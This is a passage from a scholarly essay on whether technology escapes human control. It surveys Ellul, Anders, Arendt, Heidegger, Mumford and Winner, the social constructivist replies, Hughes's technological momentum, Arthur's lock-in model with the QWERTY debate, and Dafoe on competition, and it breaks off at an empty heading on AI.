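Ellul returned to the subject in *The Technological System* (English translation 1980). *Technique and Control* quotes him as writing that technology "ultimately depends only on itself" and that people must regard it as an "organism" tending toward closure. The word "tending" qualifies the claim, and in *The Technological System* Ellul criticises one writer for believing that technology develops in the perfect void of a closed balloon. He also criticises the American author Charles Reich, who thought that long hair and bell-bottoms showed that people had mastered technology by choosing how to live. Ellul agreed with Reich that nothing can change without a change in consciousness, but thought Reich expected far too much of it.

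In a section on "the absence of feedback", Ellul argued that the technological system does not correct its errors at their source. When cars pollute a city, for example, people add filters and build ring roads, but they rarely reconsider the dependence on cars behind the problem. This fits badly with the comparison to an organism, since organisms survive by regulating themselves. If Ellul is right, technology as a whole also fails the feedback test for purpose, so it follows a course without having a goal.

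Ellul's defenders answer the charge of fatalism by pointing to his other books and his life. He became a Protestant in his youth and wrote about freedom in his theological works, which The New Atlantis argues contain a message of hope that readers of *The Technological Society* alone will miss. He also campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism, which suggests he did not think resistance was useless. Nordenhaug, who reads the sociology and the theology together, argues that technique is autonomous only as long as people believe that they are autonomous themselves, and that their tools will become mere tools again once they stop imagining that humanity is in charge.

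The reply shows that Ellul was not a fatalist. But Nordenhaug's paradox offers little practical guidance, because a society that admitted it was not in charge would still have to decide whether to build the next motorway. Ellul's campaign for the coast is more instructive, because if campaigners can sometimes stop a development that makes economic sense, then efficiency does not decide every outcome, and it matters how often they succeed.

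### Anders and Arendt on understanding

Several writers of Ellul's generation also thought that technology had escaped human control, but they disagreed about what people had lost. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people could no longer imagine what they were able to make, and he called this the "Promethean gap". His main example was the atomic bomb. People can kill thousands at once, he wrote, but they can picture perhaps ten of the dead and can mourn, or repent of killing, only one.

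Anders's gap differs from the one that worried Wiener, whose operator understands a fast machine too late to stop it. More time would help that operator, but not the bomber crew Anders had in mind. They may know exactly how powerful the bomb is and how many people live in the city, and still not take in what they are about to do. Anders thought people should train themselves to imagine the full effects of their actions.

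This claim is about comprehension and does not show that anyone has lost control. A president who cannot picture a hundred thousand deaths can still decide not to cause them, and governments have relied on numbers that nobody can imagine when signing treaties to limit nuclear weapons. Anders's gap does make control less reliable, because a crew that feels no horror at the result has one less reason to refuse.

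Anders also claimed that people were handing decisions over to machines. In his account of the Korean War, the American authorities took a decision away from General Douglas MacArthur, whose plans might have started a world war, and gave it to an "electric brain". Historians credit President Truman and his advisers with overruling MacArthur, so the story is poor evidence that a computer had taken over. But it shows that Anders thought it shameful for people to trust a machine more than themselves because it had no feelings to distort its answer.

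Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had once been married to Anders, wrote the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In it she observed with concern that scientists could no longer express in ordinary language some of what they could prove in equations and demonstrate with machines. If know-how had become permanently separated from thought, she wrote, people would become the "helpless slaves, not so much of our machines as of our know-how", at the mercy of every gadget that was technically possible, however murderous.

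Arendt argued that citizens govern themselves by talking about what to do. If they cannot talk sensibly about a technology, they cannot decide whether to use it, and those with the know-how will go ahead by default. She made this conclusion conditional on people being unable to discuss their technologies, which is only partly true. Hardly anyone can explain in plain words how a drug acts on a cell, but patients, doctors and regulators can discuss what it does to people and whether anyone should sell or take it. Public debate depends more on knowing a technology's effects than on understanding its mechanism. Arendt's worry therefore applies most to technologies whose effects even experts cannot predict.

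### Heidegger and Mumford on control

Heidegger, who had taught both Anders and Arendt, thought technology was beyond human will altogether. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he accepted that it is correct to call technology a means to an end, but said this leaves out what is essential. He saw modern technology as a way in which everything appears to people as stock to order and use. In his example, an old wooden bridge across the Rhine lets the river remain a river, while a hydroelectric plant built on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supplier of water pressure.

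In a speech the following year, Heidegger said that no group of people, and no commission of statesmen or scientists, could brake or direct the course of history in the atomic age. He thought better management would not help, because trying to master technology means treating it as one more thing to order and use. He recommended that people use technical devices but stay free enough to let go of them.

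Heidegger supports this claim about control with a claim about understanding. The engineers on the Rhine know how a turbine works, but he thought they fail to see that a river could be anything other than a source of power. Heystee points out that Heidegger saw modern technology as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old, while Ellul attributed it to five conditions that happened to coincide. Ellul's account is easier to test against historical evidence, since a historian could show that one of the conditions was missing. Examples are less effective against Heidegger's account. When he considered the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he replied that it is so only as something for the holiday industry to show to tour groups.

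Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, thought that many people had lost control to a few. In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, he argued that the first complex machine was made of human beings. The kings of Egypt built the pyramids by organising a huge labour force in which each person had a fixed task, with scribes to pass on orders and overseers to enforce them. Mumford called such an organisation, in which the king used people as machine parts, a "megamachine".

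The pyramid builders understood their work well enough, since they could see the stones they were hauling, but other people had power over it. The ancient megamachine is therefore not a case of autonomous technology, since a king directed it towards his own ends. Mumford was less sure about the modern megamachine, which he thought the atomic bomb project had created. In his 1964 essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics", he wrote that authority now lay in the system itself, and that even its managers were trapped in the organisation they had created. That is close to Ellul's view, but Mumford believed that people could leave. He thought they stayed partly because they received comfort and plenty on condition that they never asked for anything the system did not provide.

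Mumford also thought that a megamachine's reliance on people had limited what rulers could do with it. Labourers could run away and soldiers could mutiny, so a king depended to some extent on their obedience. Automation removes this dependence by using machines in place of people who might refuse orders. This gives rulers more control over what their organisation does and deprives everyone else of a way to stop it.

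## Winner on drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner made Ellul's thesis easier to test by breaking it into specific processes, none of which requires a machine with a will. People make decisions at every step, but the overall result may be one that nobody chose.

Winner began with a contradiction in how scholars write about technical change. The economist Clark Kerr, for example, wrote that the world had turned toward industrial society and could not turn back. Scholars who write this way often also describe inventors, industrialists and governments as freely choosing what to develop. Winner didn't deny that people make these choices, but he asked whether there are points in the process where nobody's will determines the final result.

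### Drift

Winner's most detailed example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied how snowmobiles changed the lives of Skolt Sámi reindeer herders in Finland in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders then found that they could round up their reindeer in one fast operation, so they stopped living close to the animals through the winter. Without that contact the reindeer went wild, and soon only a group of snowmobiles could catch them.

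The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, and many families sold their animals and eventually gave up herding. The once highly egalitarian community now had clear winners and losers, and some people were unemployed, which nobody in the traditional culture had been.

The herders chose snowmobiles to herd faster, and they succeeded. Winner distinguishes that choice from the adaptive responses that followed. Once the reindeer had gone wild, a herder on skis could no longer keep up, so later buyers hardly had the choice that the first buyers had.

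Winner calls this kind of change technological drift. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and these then interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. When a badly built supertanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, investigators can identify who designed the hull and who ordered the ship. But nobody chose the whole combination of ship design, corporate structure and shipping rules that led to the wreck, and nobody consulted the people who use the beach about any of it.

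Drift is a particular problem for democracy because people can't organise against a harm they don't know is coming. Many American political scientists thought that citizens protect their interests by forming groups, but by the time people notice polluted air or lost privacy, the technology responsible is already in place, and they can only ask for compensation or a better share of the benefits. Winner called this "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the door once the horses have gone.

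Reformers in the 1970s proposed that governments should study the effects of new technologies in advance and help the people affected to organise. Winner doubted that more research would be enough, because he thought societies didn't really want to know the effects. Unintended consequences, he wrote, are "not not intended". The people who introduce a technology seldom plan either to cause its side effects or to prevent them. They expect it to have uses they cannot yet name, as the computer did, and they accept unknown harms in exchange for unknown benefits. He called the result a "voluntary determinism", which works only as long as nobody demands to know the outcome too early.

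This explains why harms that people could easily have predicted still take them by surprise. Winner points out that city officials could have measured rising traffic noise and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. However, he exaggerates when he says that precautions against new technologies were virtually unheard of until recently. American law had since 1938 required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Unforeseen consequences are also much older than modern technology, and Winner quotes a warning about them from the Athenian statesman Solon. He replies that people expect to be able to choose and control technologies in particular.

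### The technological imperative

A technological imperative is something people have to provide before a technology will work, whereas drift concerns what happens afterwards. A car is useless without roads, fuel and mechanics, and each of these has its own requirements, such as refineries for fuel. Someone who wants the car to work has to supply what Winner calls "the entire set of means to the means".

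Some of the requirements are new scarcities. Donor hearts, for example, became scarce only once surgeons learned to transplant them. Other requirements form long chains. Winner takes one example from the historian David Landes's account of the Industrial Revolution. Textile machines needed steam engines, and both needed iron, which took more coal to make. Factories also had to bring in materials and send out goods, which encouraged people to build railways and steamships, and these used still more iron and coal.

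If people want something and have chosen a means to it, they must provide everything it requires. Kant called commands of this form hypothetical imperatives, because they bind only someone who wants the end. A society could therefore escape the requirement by giving up the end or choosing another means, so nothing may seem to be out of control.

But people often discover the requirements only after they have committed. Suppose a town can get people to work by building roads for £60 million or a tram line for £80 million, and it chooses the roads. After spending the £60 million, the council learns that the roads also need £50 million of bridges before they can carry the traffic. Finishing the roads now costs £50 million, while the tram line would still cost £80 million, so the council pays for the bridges. It has spent £110 million on the option that had looked cheaper. Each decision was sensible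 given what the councillors knew, and they were free to choose the tram line throughout.

Winner adds that these requirements gain moral force when people depend on a technology to live. Once homes and hospitals run on electricity, anyone who opposes a new power station seems foolish or malicious, even if the town could use less power. Requirements can also change a society before the technology arrives. Governments that want to industrialise study industrialised countries and rebuild their own institutions to match.

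Winner concedes that this logic isn't unique to technology, and compares having a technology to having a child. Parents who discover how much a child needs have fewer acceptable options than before, but they have not lost control of their lives to the child's will. The same is true of a country that depends on cars.

### Reverse adaptation

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Satisfying the narrower wish also supports the whole system needed to satisfy it. Winner says he voted for the electricity company's whole network every time he switched on his electric typewriter.

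The New Atlantis's example of standardised tests suggested that measuring instruments can also change the ends they serve. Computer-scored American college admission tests could assess only what a student could show by marking squares with a pencil for four hours. Many students spent much of their last year at school practising for them, and people began to worry that pupils were forgetting how to write. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing unless the College Board tested it.

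People can still change an instrument like this. The College Board added an essay to the SAT, its main admission test, in 2005 and dropped it in 2021. But the teachers' warning shows how far the adaptation had gone, since they wanted to rescue writing by putting it in the test.

Winner thinks reverse adaptation matters most in large organisations that run complex technologies. When he writes that "the system" takes control of its surroundings, he means the whole organisation, including the people in it. A car company that depends on outside suppliers risks idle production lines, so its managers have good reason to bring the suppliers under their control. The managers may have similar reasons to control the people who are supposed to direct the company.

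Customers are supposed to discipline a firm by refusing to buy. Drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner describes how firms avoid this discipline by buying their suppliers and outlets, using their size to set prices, or signing long contracts, preferably with the government. They also advertise to create demand for whatever they can make. He does not call the resulting needs false, because someone who wants an automatic garage door opener really does want one, but he argues that demand cannot direct a company that has produced it.

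Regulators and legislators are supposed to limit what firms do, but Winner notes that railways, oil companies and utilities have often dominated the agencies responsible for them. He therefore rejects the view he finds in Ellul, that technological development ends with a powerful state in charge of everything. He thinks public bodies are the best examples of organisations that write their own instructions, and names the US Army Corps of Engineers.

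An organisation can also outlive its purpose. After NASA had put people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies on asteroids. According to Winner, every proposal rested on the argument that the country should not break up such a capable team. If no new mission is available, officials can announce a crisis. The armed forces of two rival countries can each cite the other's weapons as a reason to build more. In the 1970s, power companies spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis.

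These examples are familiar, but Winner doesn't say how common such behaviour is. He suggests working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows each pattern, with ends directing means or means directing ends, but says that doing so isn't his purpose. One of his own examples also counts against him. He lists the American supersonic airliner among the projects that aerospace firms needed more than the country did, but Congress had cut off its funding in 1971 despite the firms' lobbying.

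### Loss of agency

Winner argues that people also lose control because, as knowledge grows, each person understands a smaller share of it. They must take most of their surroundings on trust, and it becomes hard to say who could redirect the whole system. His examples of the danger come mostly from war.

In the summer of 1966, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam to stop it from supporting the war in the South. Military intelligence carefully counted the bridges and railway lines destroyed. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses reviewed the campaign and found that it had produced no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war at its current level, and had strengthened popular support for the North Vietnamese government. Officials had studied the bombing and the war in the South separately, and nobody had adequately checked whether one affected the other.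 The analysts then recommended a barrier of new weapons and sensors, which would need repeated improvement as the North Vietnamese learned to overcome it.

On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's army to mobilise for a war against both Russia and France. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done. Just one of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare. The historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner takes the story, cites evidence that the army could have changed the plan. The Kaiser failed to stop the advance because he didn't know enough about the plan to overrule Moltke, and a better-informed ruler might have succeeded.

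Large organisations also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. At his trial in 1961, Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, claimed he had been a small cog in a vast machine. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar argument about the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Calley said he was too low in the army to be responsible, and his superiors said they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner observes that both closeness to the deed and distance from it served as excuses, and he describes complex organisations as "vast webs of extenuating circumstances".

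Courts convicted both men despite their excuse, but Calley was the only soldier convicted over My Lai. The greater danger is probably that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care beforehand. Winner mentions a retired general who had noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed from a distance were much more willing to use enormous firepower. This is only one man's impression, and Winner acknowledges that he knew of no rigorous study of how automated warfare affects soldiers.

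### Fear of machines and captivity to people

Winner reports two objections to the idea of autonomous technology. The political theorist George Kateb connected the idea with a fear of machines, and the industrial engineer Seymour Melman held that people are captives only of other people.

Winner's discussion of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* suggests an answer to Kateb. In the films, the monster is dangerous because an assistant has given it a criminal's brain. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away from a creature that has done no harm and does nothing to help it live among people. It becomes violent only after everyone has rejected it. Winner likewise describes technology as an "unfinished creation, largely forgotten and uncared for", and denies that it is evil in itself. He wants people to take more interest in how their machines work and what they do, whereas someone who was simply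 afraid of machines would want fewer of them.

Melman's objection is harder to answer, because every example in the book involves people putting pressure on other people. Marx had made a similar point about the factory, arguing that the capitalist was the master behind the machinery that seemed to rule the workers. Winner replies that theorists such as Ellul no longer think such a master is necessary. In their view, an elite's privileges prove only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride", not that it steers. In a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes, Winner asks whether certain requirements govern an advanced society regardless of the character of those in power.

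Researchers could investigate this by looking at what happens when an organisation's leaders change. If a new board with different values behaves much as the old one did, blaming the people in charge doesn't explain much. Melman could still say that the board is constrained by competitors and shareholders, who are people too. But people can constrain the board without any one of them being able to stop it. A Skolt herder needed a snowmobile partly because his neighbours had bought theirs, and no single neighbour could have restored the old way of herding by selling his.

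### Winner's verdict on technological determinism

The strongest form of technological determinism holds that a society's technology is the fundamental condition affecting everything else in it, and that technological change is the most important source of social change. Winner thinks nobody can prove this. Climate, religion, markets and politics also change societies, and they influence which technologies people build.

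He also doesn't think people should dismiss the subject after making this point, as he believes many historians do. He prefers a modest version that he finds in Marx, in which people make their world and are also shaped by it. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, kept to this middle position. He agreed that anyone who ignores the social and economic forces behind technology won't get far, but warned that this correction, taken literally, implies that technical things don't matter at all.

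### How much is out of control

Winner invites any reader who doubts him to send a list of technological changes that people really chose, and promises to agree and reply with a list of his own. He claims only that the word "chosen" does not describe some important kinds of change. This is much weaker than Ellul's claim that people no longer choose, and much easier to defend.

Winner himself also says that technology continues to change without much guidance partly because people are inclined to let it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his feeling about developing the hydrogen bomb changed once he saw how to build it, because the design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it. Molecular biologists paused some of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975. Winner stresses how short the pause was, but it also shows that scientists could stop when they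 decided to.

His evidence therefore shows more clearly that technology is uncontrolled than that it is uncontrollable. To show that it is uncontrollable, he would need cases in which people foresaw a technology's effects, tried seriously to prevent them and failed. The Skolt herders didn't foresee the effects, and most of the cities he describes never tried to limit their traffic noise.

Reverse adaptation is the most serious threat to control, because it affects whether people will try to exercise it. Under drift and imperatives, people can still recognise that something has gone wrong, as the herders who lost their reindeer surely did. But someone who has come to think of mobility as owning a car will judge a town by how well it serves drivers, and may see a town full of roads as a success.

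## Replies from historians and sociologists of technology

In the decade after Winner published *Autonomous Technology*, most historians and sociologists of technology came to reject the idea that technology follows a course of its own. Sociologists who study how people argue over a new design concede almost nothing to Winner and Ellul, while scholars who study rivalry between states and firms concede a good deal.

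Historians and sociologists of technology were reacting partly against an older way of writing history. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of a five-volume history of technology from the 1950s. Its chapters on electricity describe a series of increasingly complex generators, and the editors leave the effects on society to a closing essay, so a reader could easily conclude that generators improve by themselves.

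### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the programme for the social construction of technology, which explains an artifact's form by the groups that gave it meaning and settled disputes over it. They took Bloor's rule that researchers should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same terms and applied it to machines. On this approach, a historian can't explain a design's success by saying it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

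Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. The usual model in the 1870s and early 1880s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Most riders were "young men of means and nerve" who cycled for sport. Women were supposed to ride tricycles, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that bicycling might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to throw stones at the riders or push sticks through the wheels. Pinch and Bijker treat the young men, the women and the bicycle's opponents as relevant social groups, since the bicycle meant something to each of them, and they count a feature of the design as a problem only if some group sees it as one.

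The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement can end. John Dunlop and his supporters offered it as a way to reduce vibration. But sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, the public thought the tyre looked ridiculous, and most engineers thought it monstrous. When air tyres were first fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed, but the bicycle outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer competed on anything else. The sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, without agreeing that they needed protection from vibration.

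Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute closure. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, explain that designers stop changing an artifact once every relevant group accepts that it works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense. Closure can also be rhetorical, as when the makers of the Facile bicycle advertised its "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous.

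Pinch and Bijker's example of the bicycle tyre counts against Ellul's claim that measurement leaves people nothing to decide. A stopwatch could show which tyre was faster, but that could determine which tyre people chose only once they cared about speed. Pinch and Bijker add that a race track may be a poor test of how a bicycle performs on ordinary roads.

However, the tyre also had to be faster, because its supporters could hardly have won over the sporting cyclists by redefining the problem if it had lost its races. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes a strong form of constructivism from a mild one, and only the mild form allows a technology's own properties to help explain what happens to it. Vincenti, in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, supports the mild form with the case of Edison's electric lighting. A 100-watt lamp draws 1 amp at 100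 volts but 10 amps at 10 volts. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the low-voltage lamp wastes 100 times as much power in the same wire. Edison had to buy far more copper or invent a lamp with a high resistance, and he chose the lamp. The price of gas lighting influenced what he wanted to build, but no social group could change how much heat a given current produces in a given wire.

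### Machine tools and missiles

The American historian David Noble studied a case where some groups had far more power than others. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on punched tape. The US Air Force paid to develop numerical control and then bought machines for its contractors, while record-playback got little support.

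Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control over record-playback partly because they expected it to move decisions from the shop floor to the office. With record-playback, the machinist who made the recording still set the pace and method of the work. Noble also found that the managers were partly wrong, since factories still needed skilled operators to catch errors in the numerical control tapes.

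Numerical control had a technical advantage because it could guide a tool through complicated curves that no machinist could cut by hand. The Air Force needed such curves for its aircraft, but many ordinary workshops did not. Nobody spent comparable money on record-playback, so it is impossible to know how good it might have become for those workshops. Noble's case is therefore stronger evidence that the military and managers influenced the choice than that they chose the worse machine.

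In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the steady improvement in the accuracy of American nuclear missiles from the 1950s onwards, a trend that looked even more like the natural course of technology. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land, and this radius kept shrinking with new missiles.

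MacKenzie found that many people had worked to keep making missiles more accurate. Guidance laboratories promoted greater accuracy, and Air Force officers wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy's first submarine missiles needed less accuracy because their targets were mainly cities. MacKenzie compared the missiles with airliners, which navigated with similar gyroscopes. Once airline navigation was good enough, customers cared more about reliability and cost, and the pressure for greater accuracy faded.

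He concluded that a technical trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If engineers expect next year's guidance system to be better, they plan for it, ask for money to build it and fear that rivals will build it first. When they succeed, the improvement seems inevitable. Ellul had observed the same regular progress but missed how much it depended on people's expectations. But a single engineer can't easily change those expectations, because one who stops believing in the trend will probably be replaced by one who still does.

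### Winner on the empty black box

Winner criticized the constructivists in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box is a device that people describe only by its inputs and outputs. The constructivists had promised to open such boxes and reveal the social choices inside. Winner agreed that they had described the origins of particular machines in useful detail, but thought they had neglected what matters most about technology.

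Winner complained that social constructivists study how a technology arises but pay hardly any attention to what it does to people afterwards. He also criticized their treatment of "relevant social groups", arguing that a sociologist who follows the arguments over a design will find the groups that took part but can easily miss those that had no voice or were deliberately excluded. He thought the school also ignored deeper economic and cultural patterns behind design choices and refused to judge whether those choices were good.

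The bicycle study partly answers the charge of exclusion, since it includes women whom custom kept off the Ordinary and people who wanted no bicycles at all. But Pinch and Bijker admit that they had yet to reach the stage of their programme that would relate a machine's design to wider politics. Klein and Kleinman later criticised the school for assuming that groups meet as equals. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also questions whether it can deal adequately with conflict between groups.

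Constructivists did later study the effects of technology. In 1996 Ronald Kline and Pinch described how American farmers, some of whom had at first attacked cars, began using them to power washing machines and farm equipment. This is evidence that users can give a machine new meanings after it leaves the factory, but it does not show that a farmer could later manage without a car.

Winner's best-known example has problems too. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he repeated the story that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building, made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses. This supposedly kept poor and Black people, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. Joerges argues in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is untrue. Parkway rules excluded buses anyway, so it is doubtful that the height of the bridges kept anyone away.

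The error weakens that example, but Winner's complaint about neglected consequences does not depend on it. The bicycle study explains how people settled on a design. The autonomous technology thesis, at least in Winner's version, is mostly about what happens later, when a herder needs a snowmobile or a town needs bridges for its roads. Someone can accept Pinch and Bijker's whole account of the tyre and still think people lose control of a technology once it spreads.

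### Momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes a technical system while it is young, and the system shapes society once it is large. He called this technological momentum. His definition of a system covered people and organisations as well as equipment. An electric power system, for example, includes generators and wires, the companies that own them, the banks that lend to those companies and the colleges that train their engineers.

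In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared how electricity developed in Chicago, Berlin and London. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same inventions, but by 1913 one company dominated supply in Chicago while London had 65 suppliers using ten frequencies. British law and local politics favoured small suppliers. Hughes also described English town councils that held up electrification for years. According to the introduction to the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, such episodes convinced him that people can tame technology.

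Commercial strategy partly explains the difference. Hughes recounts in *American Genesis* that Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago company, liked to show charts comparing his business with London's. London's suppliers charged a high price and sold little, whereas Insull kept cutting prices to sell more. His strategy was based on the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Suppose a power station supplies 100 megawatts of lighting for four hours each evening and stands idle the rest of the day. It produces 400 megawatt-hours out of a possible 2,400, a load factor of about 17%. If factories then take 60 megawatts for ten hours during the day, output rises to 1,000 megawatt-hours and the load factor to about 42%, without a new generator. The company can spread the station's cost over more sales, lower its prices and attract more customers.

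Once a system has grown this way, many people have reasons to keep it. The owners have borrowed money to build it, the engineers have skills worth less elsewhere, and the customers have bought machines that fit its voltage. Hughes called this momentum because a large system, like a heavy moving body, is hard to stop or turn. *Momentum*, an introduction to his idea, accepts that some of the forces steering development come from technology itself but rejects the view that technology is fate.

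Hughes comes close to Ellul in his account of the gyrocompass. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed ships' magnetic compasses, and the errors became more serious as better guns let ships fire over longer distances. Elmer Sperry was among the inventors who solved the problem with a compass that did not rely on magnetism. One improvement had created the need for another, as Ellul's idea of self-augmentation predicts. But Hughes also points out, where Ellul plays down such factors, that an arms race paid for the research and that Sperry often had to set up his own companies because established manufacturers would not risk their existing products on a new invention.

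Ellul's supporters could test his thesis by asking whether rich societies with the same technical means end up using them in the same way. In the comparison of cities, London and Chicago did not for more than thirty years. The result is less damaging to Ellul over a longer period, because Parliament began building a national grid in 1926 and standardised the frequency. Even so, London's experience shows that politics could delay the efficient arrangement for a generation.

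Hughes also thought that a large system could lose its momentum and change direction when accidents, catastrophes and changes of mind came together. American electricity companies had long seemed unassailable, but after the energy crisis of the 1970s Congress made them buy power from independent producers. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds later phases to Hughes's account, in which people rebuild a mature system, fight over it or let it decay.

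The concept of momentum therefore preserves much of Winner's position. Large technologies constrain people, including those who run them, and the constraint grows with time. The concept also gives his opponents reason for hope, because people have real choices while a technology is young, though that is also when they know least about its effects.

### Lock-in

The metaphor of momentum gives no exact size beyond which people cannot leave a system. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur gave an exact answer for a simple case, in which customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two new technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them.

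Suppose half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B. A buyer who leans towards A values A at 10 and B at 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one she chooses. If *a* people have already bought A and *b* have bought B, she prefers B when

8 + 0.1*b* > 10 + 0.1*a*

which is the same as *b* − *a* > 20. With 40 earlier buyers of A and 61 of B, for example, A is worth 14 to her and B is worth 14.1, so she buys B. Buyers who lean towards B were going to choose it anyway. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead can only grow. The opposite happens if A gets more than 20 ahead.

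Until one technology leads by 21 buyers, each buyer raises or lowers the lead by one, as in a coin-tossing game. The lead is certain to reach 21 eventually, which takes an average of 21² = 441 buyers, and each technology is equally likely to win. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which they arrived, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one.

The winner can also be worse for everyone, even when each buyer makes the best choice available. Suppose each adopter of A adds 0.12 instead of 0.1, because A has more room for improvement. If the first 21 buyers all happen to lean towards B, B still takes over, since it is then worth 10.1 to a buyer who leans towards A, while A is worth only 10. After 1,000 sales, B is worth 108 to buyers who lean towards A and 110 to those who lean towards B. Had A sold 1,000 instead, it would be worth 130 to the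 first group and 128 to the second.

In the original version with equal benefits, a government could stop lock-in to B at the start by paying the next buyer who leans towards A slightly more than 0.1 to choose it. Once B leads by 1,000, the payment has to exceed 98. This is a numerical example of Winner's "barndoor closure", since the harm from a bad standard becomes obvious only as the cost of changing it rises.

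The standard real example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout dates from the 1870s, when designers were trying to stop the typewriter's bars from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

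Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy's report compared its groups of typists badly, and Dvorak was then one of the Navy's experts on such studies. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that, they improved no faster than typists who had extra training on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that if a better standard were worth the cost of switching, some business would find a way to profit from it.

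They seriously weakened the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard. But a standard can be locked in without being bad, and Arthur's model produces lock-in even when the two technologies are equally good. For the question of control, it matters more that nobody chose QWERTY for the world and that an individual typist can do little about it. To show that people are trapped with a worse technology, an economist needs a case in which a better one was available and the benefits of switching clearly exceeded the cost.

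Lock-in gives the autonomous technology thesis a mechanism that requires no mysterious force. It also limits the thesis, because buyers who could agree in advance on the better technology would avoid being locked in to a worse one.

### Selection by competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that scholars had been too quick to use "technological determinism" as an insult. He proposed that military and economic competition can push societies along a path that is hard to avoid, even though people choose every step. As in Ellul's argument from competition, war and bankruptcy remove the states and firms that fall behind, leaving those that adopted the new weapon or process or copied the ones that did.

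The same thing can happen more slowly without wars or bankruptcies. Suppose ten countries have economies of equal size, and five adopt a technology that raises their growth from 1% to 3% a year. After 50 years the adopters produce about 73% of the group's total output, and after 100 years about 88%. The technology comes to dominate the group's economy even though no country changes its decision about whether to adopt it.

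Japan copied the West under threat. When American warships arrived in 1853, many Japanese leaders wanted to keep foreigners and their ways out. Within a few decades a new government had built a Western-style army, railways and factories, and had abolished the privileges of the samurai. Its members debated each reform and could have rejected any of them, but they had seen what European powers did to weaker countries.

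Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending largely on the scale of analysis. Competition may make it very likely that industrial states will have powerful armies without determining what kind of machine tools they use. MacKenzie's study of missiles is a useful test of this view. The Soviet Union and the United States were intense rivals, yet the American Air Force and Navy disagreed about how much accuracy deterrence required. If the United States could have survived with either level of accuracy, rivalry did not determine which one it chose.

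Dafoe concedes the most to the autonomy thesis, since he accepts that technology can be out of the control of everyone who uses it. He also corrects the weakness in Ellul's argument from competition by explicitly treating rivalry as a political and economic cause. The danger that each competitor poses to the others drives the process, so it should weaken where a state has no serious rivals or where rivals can verify that everyone is keeping an agreement.

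### Determinism in talk about AI

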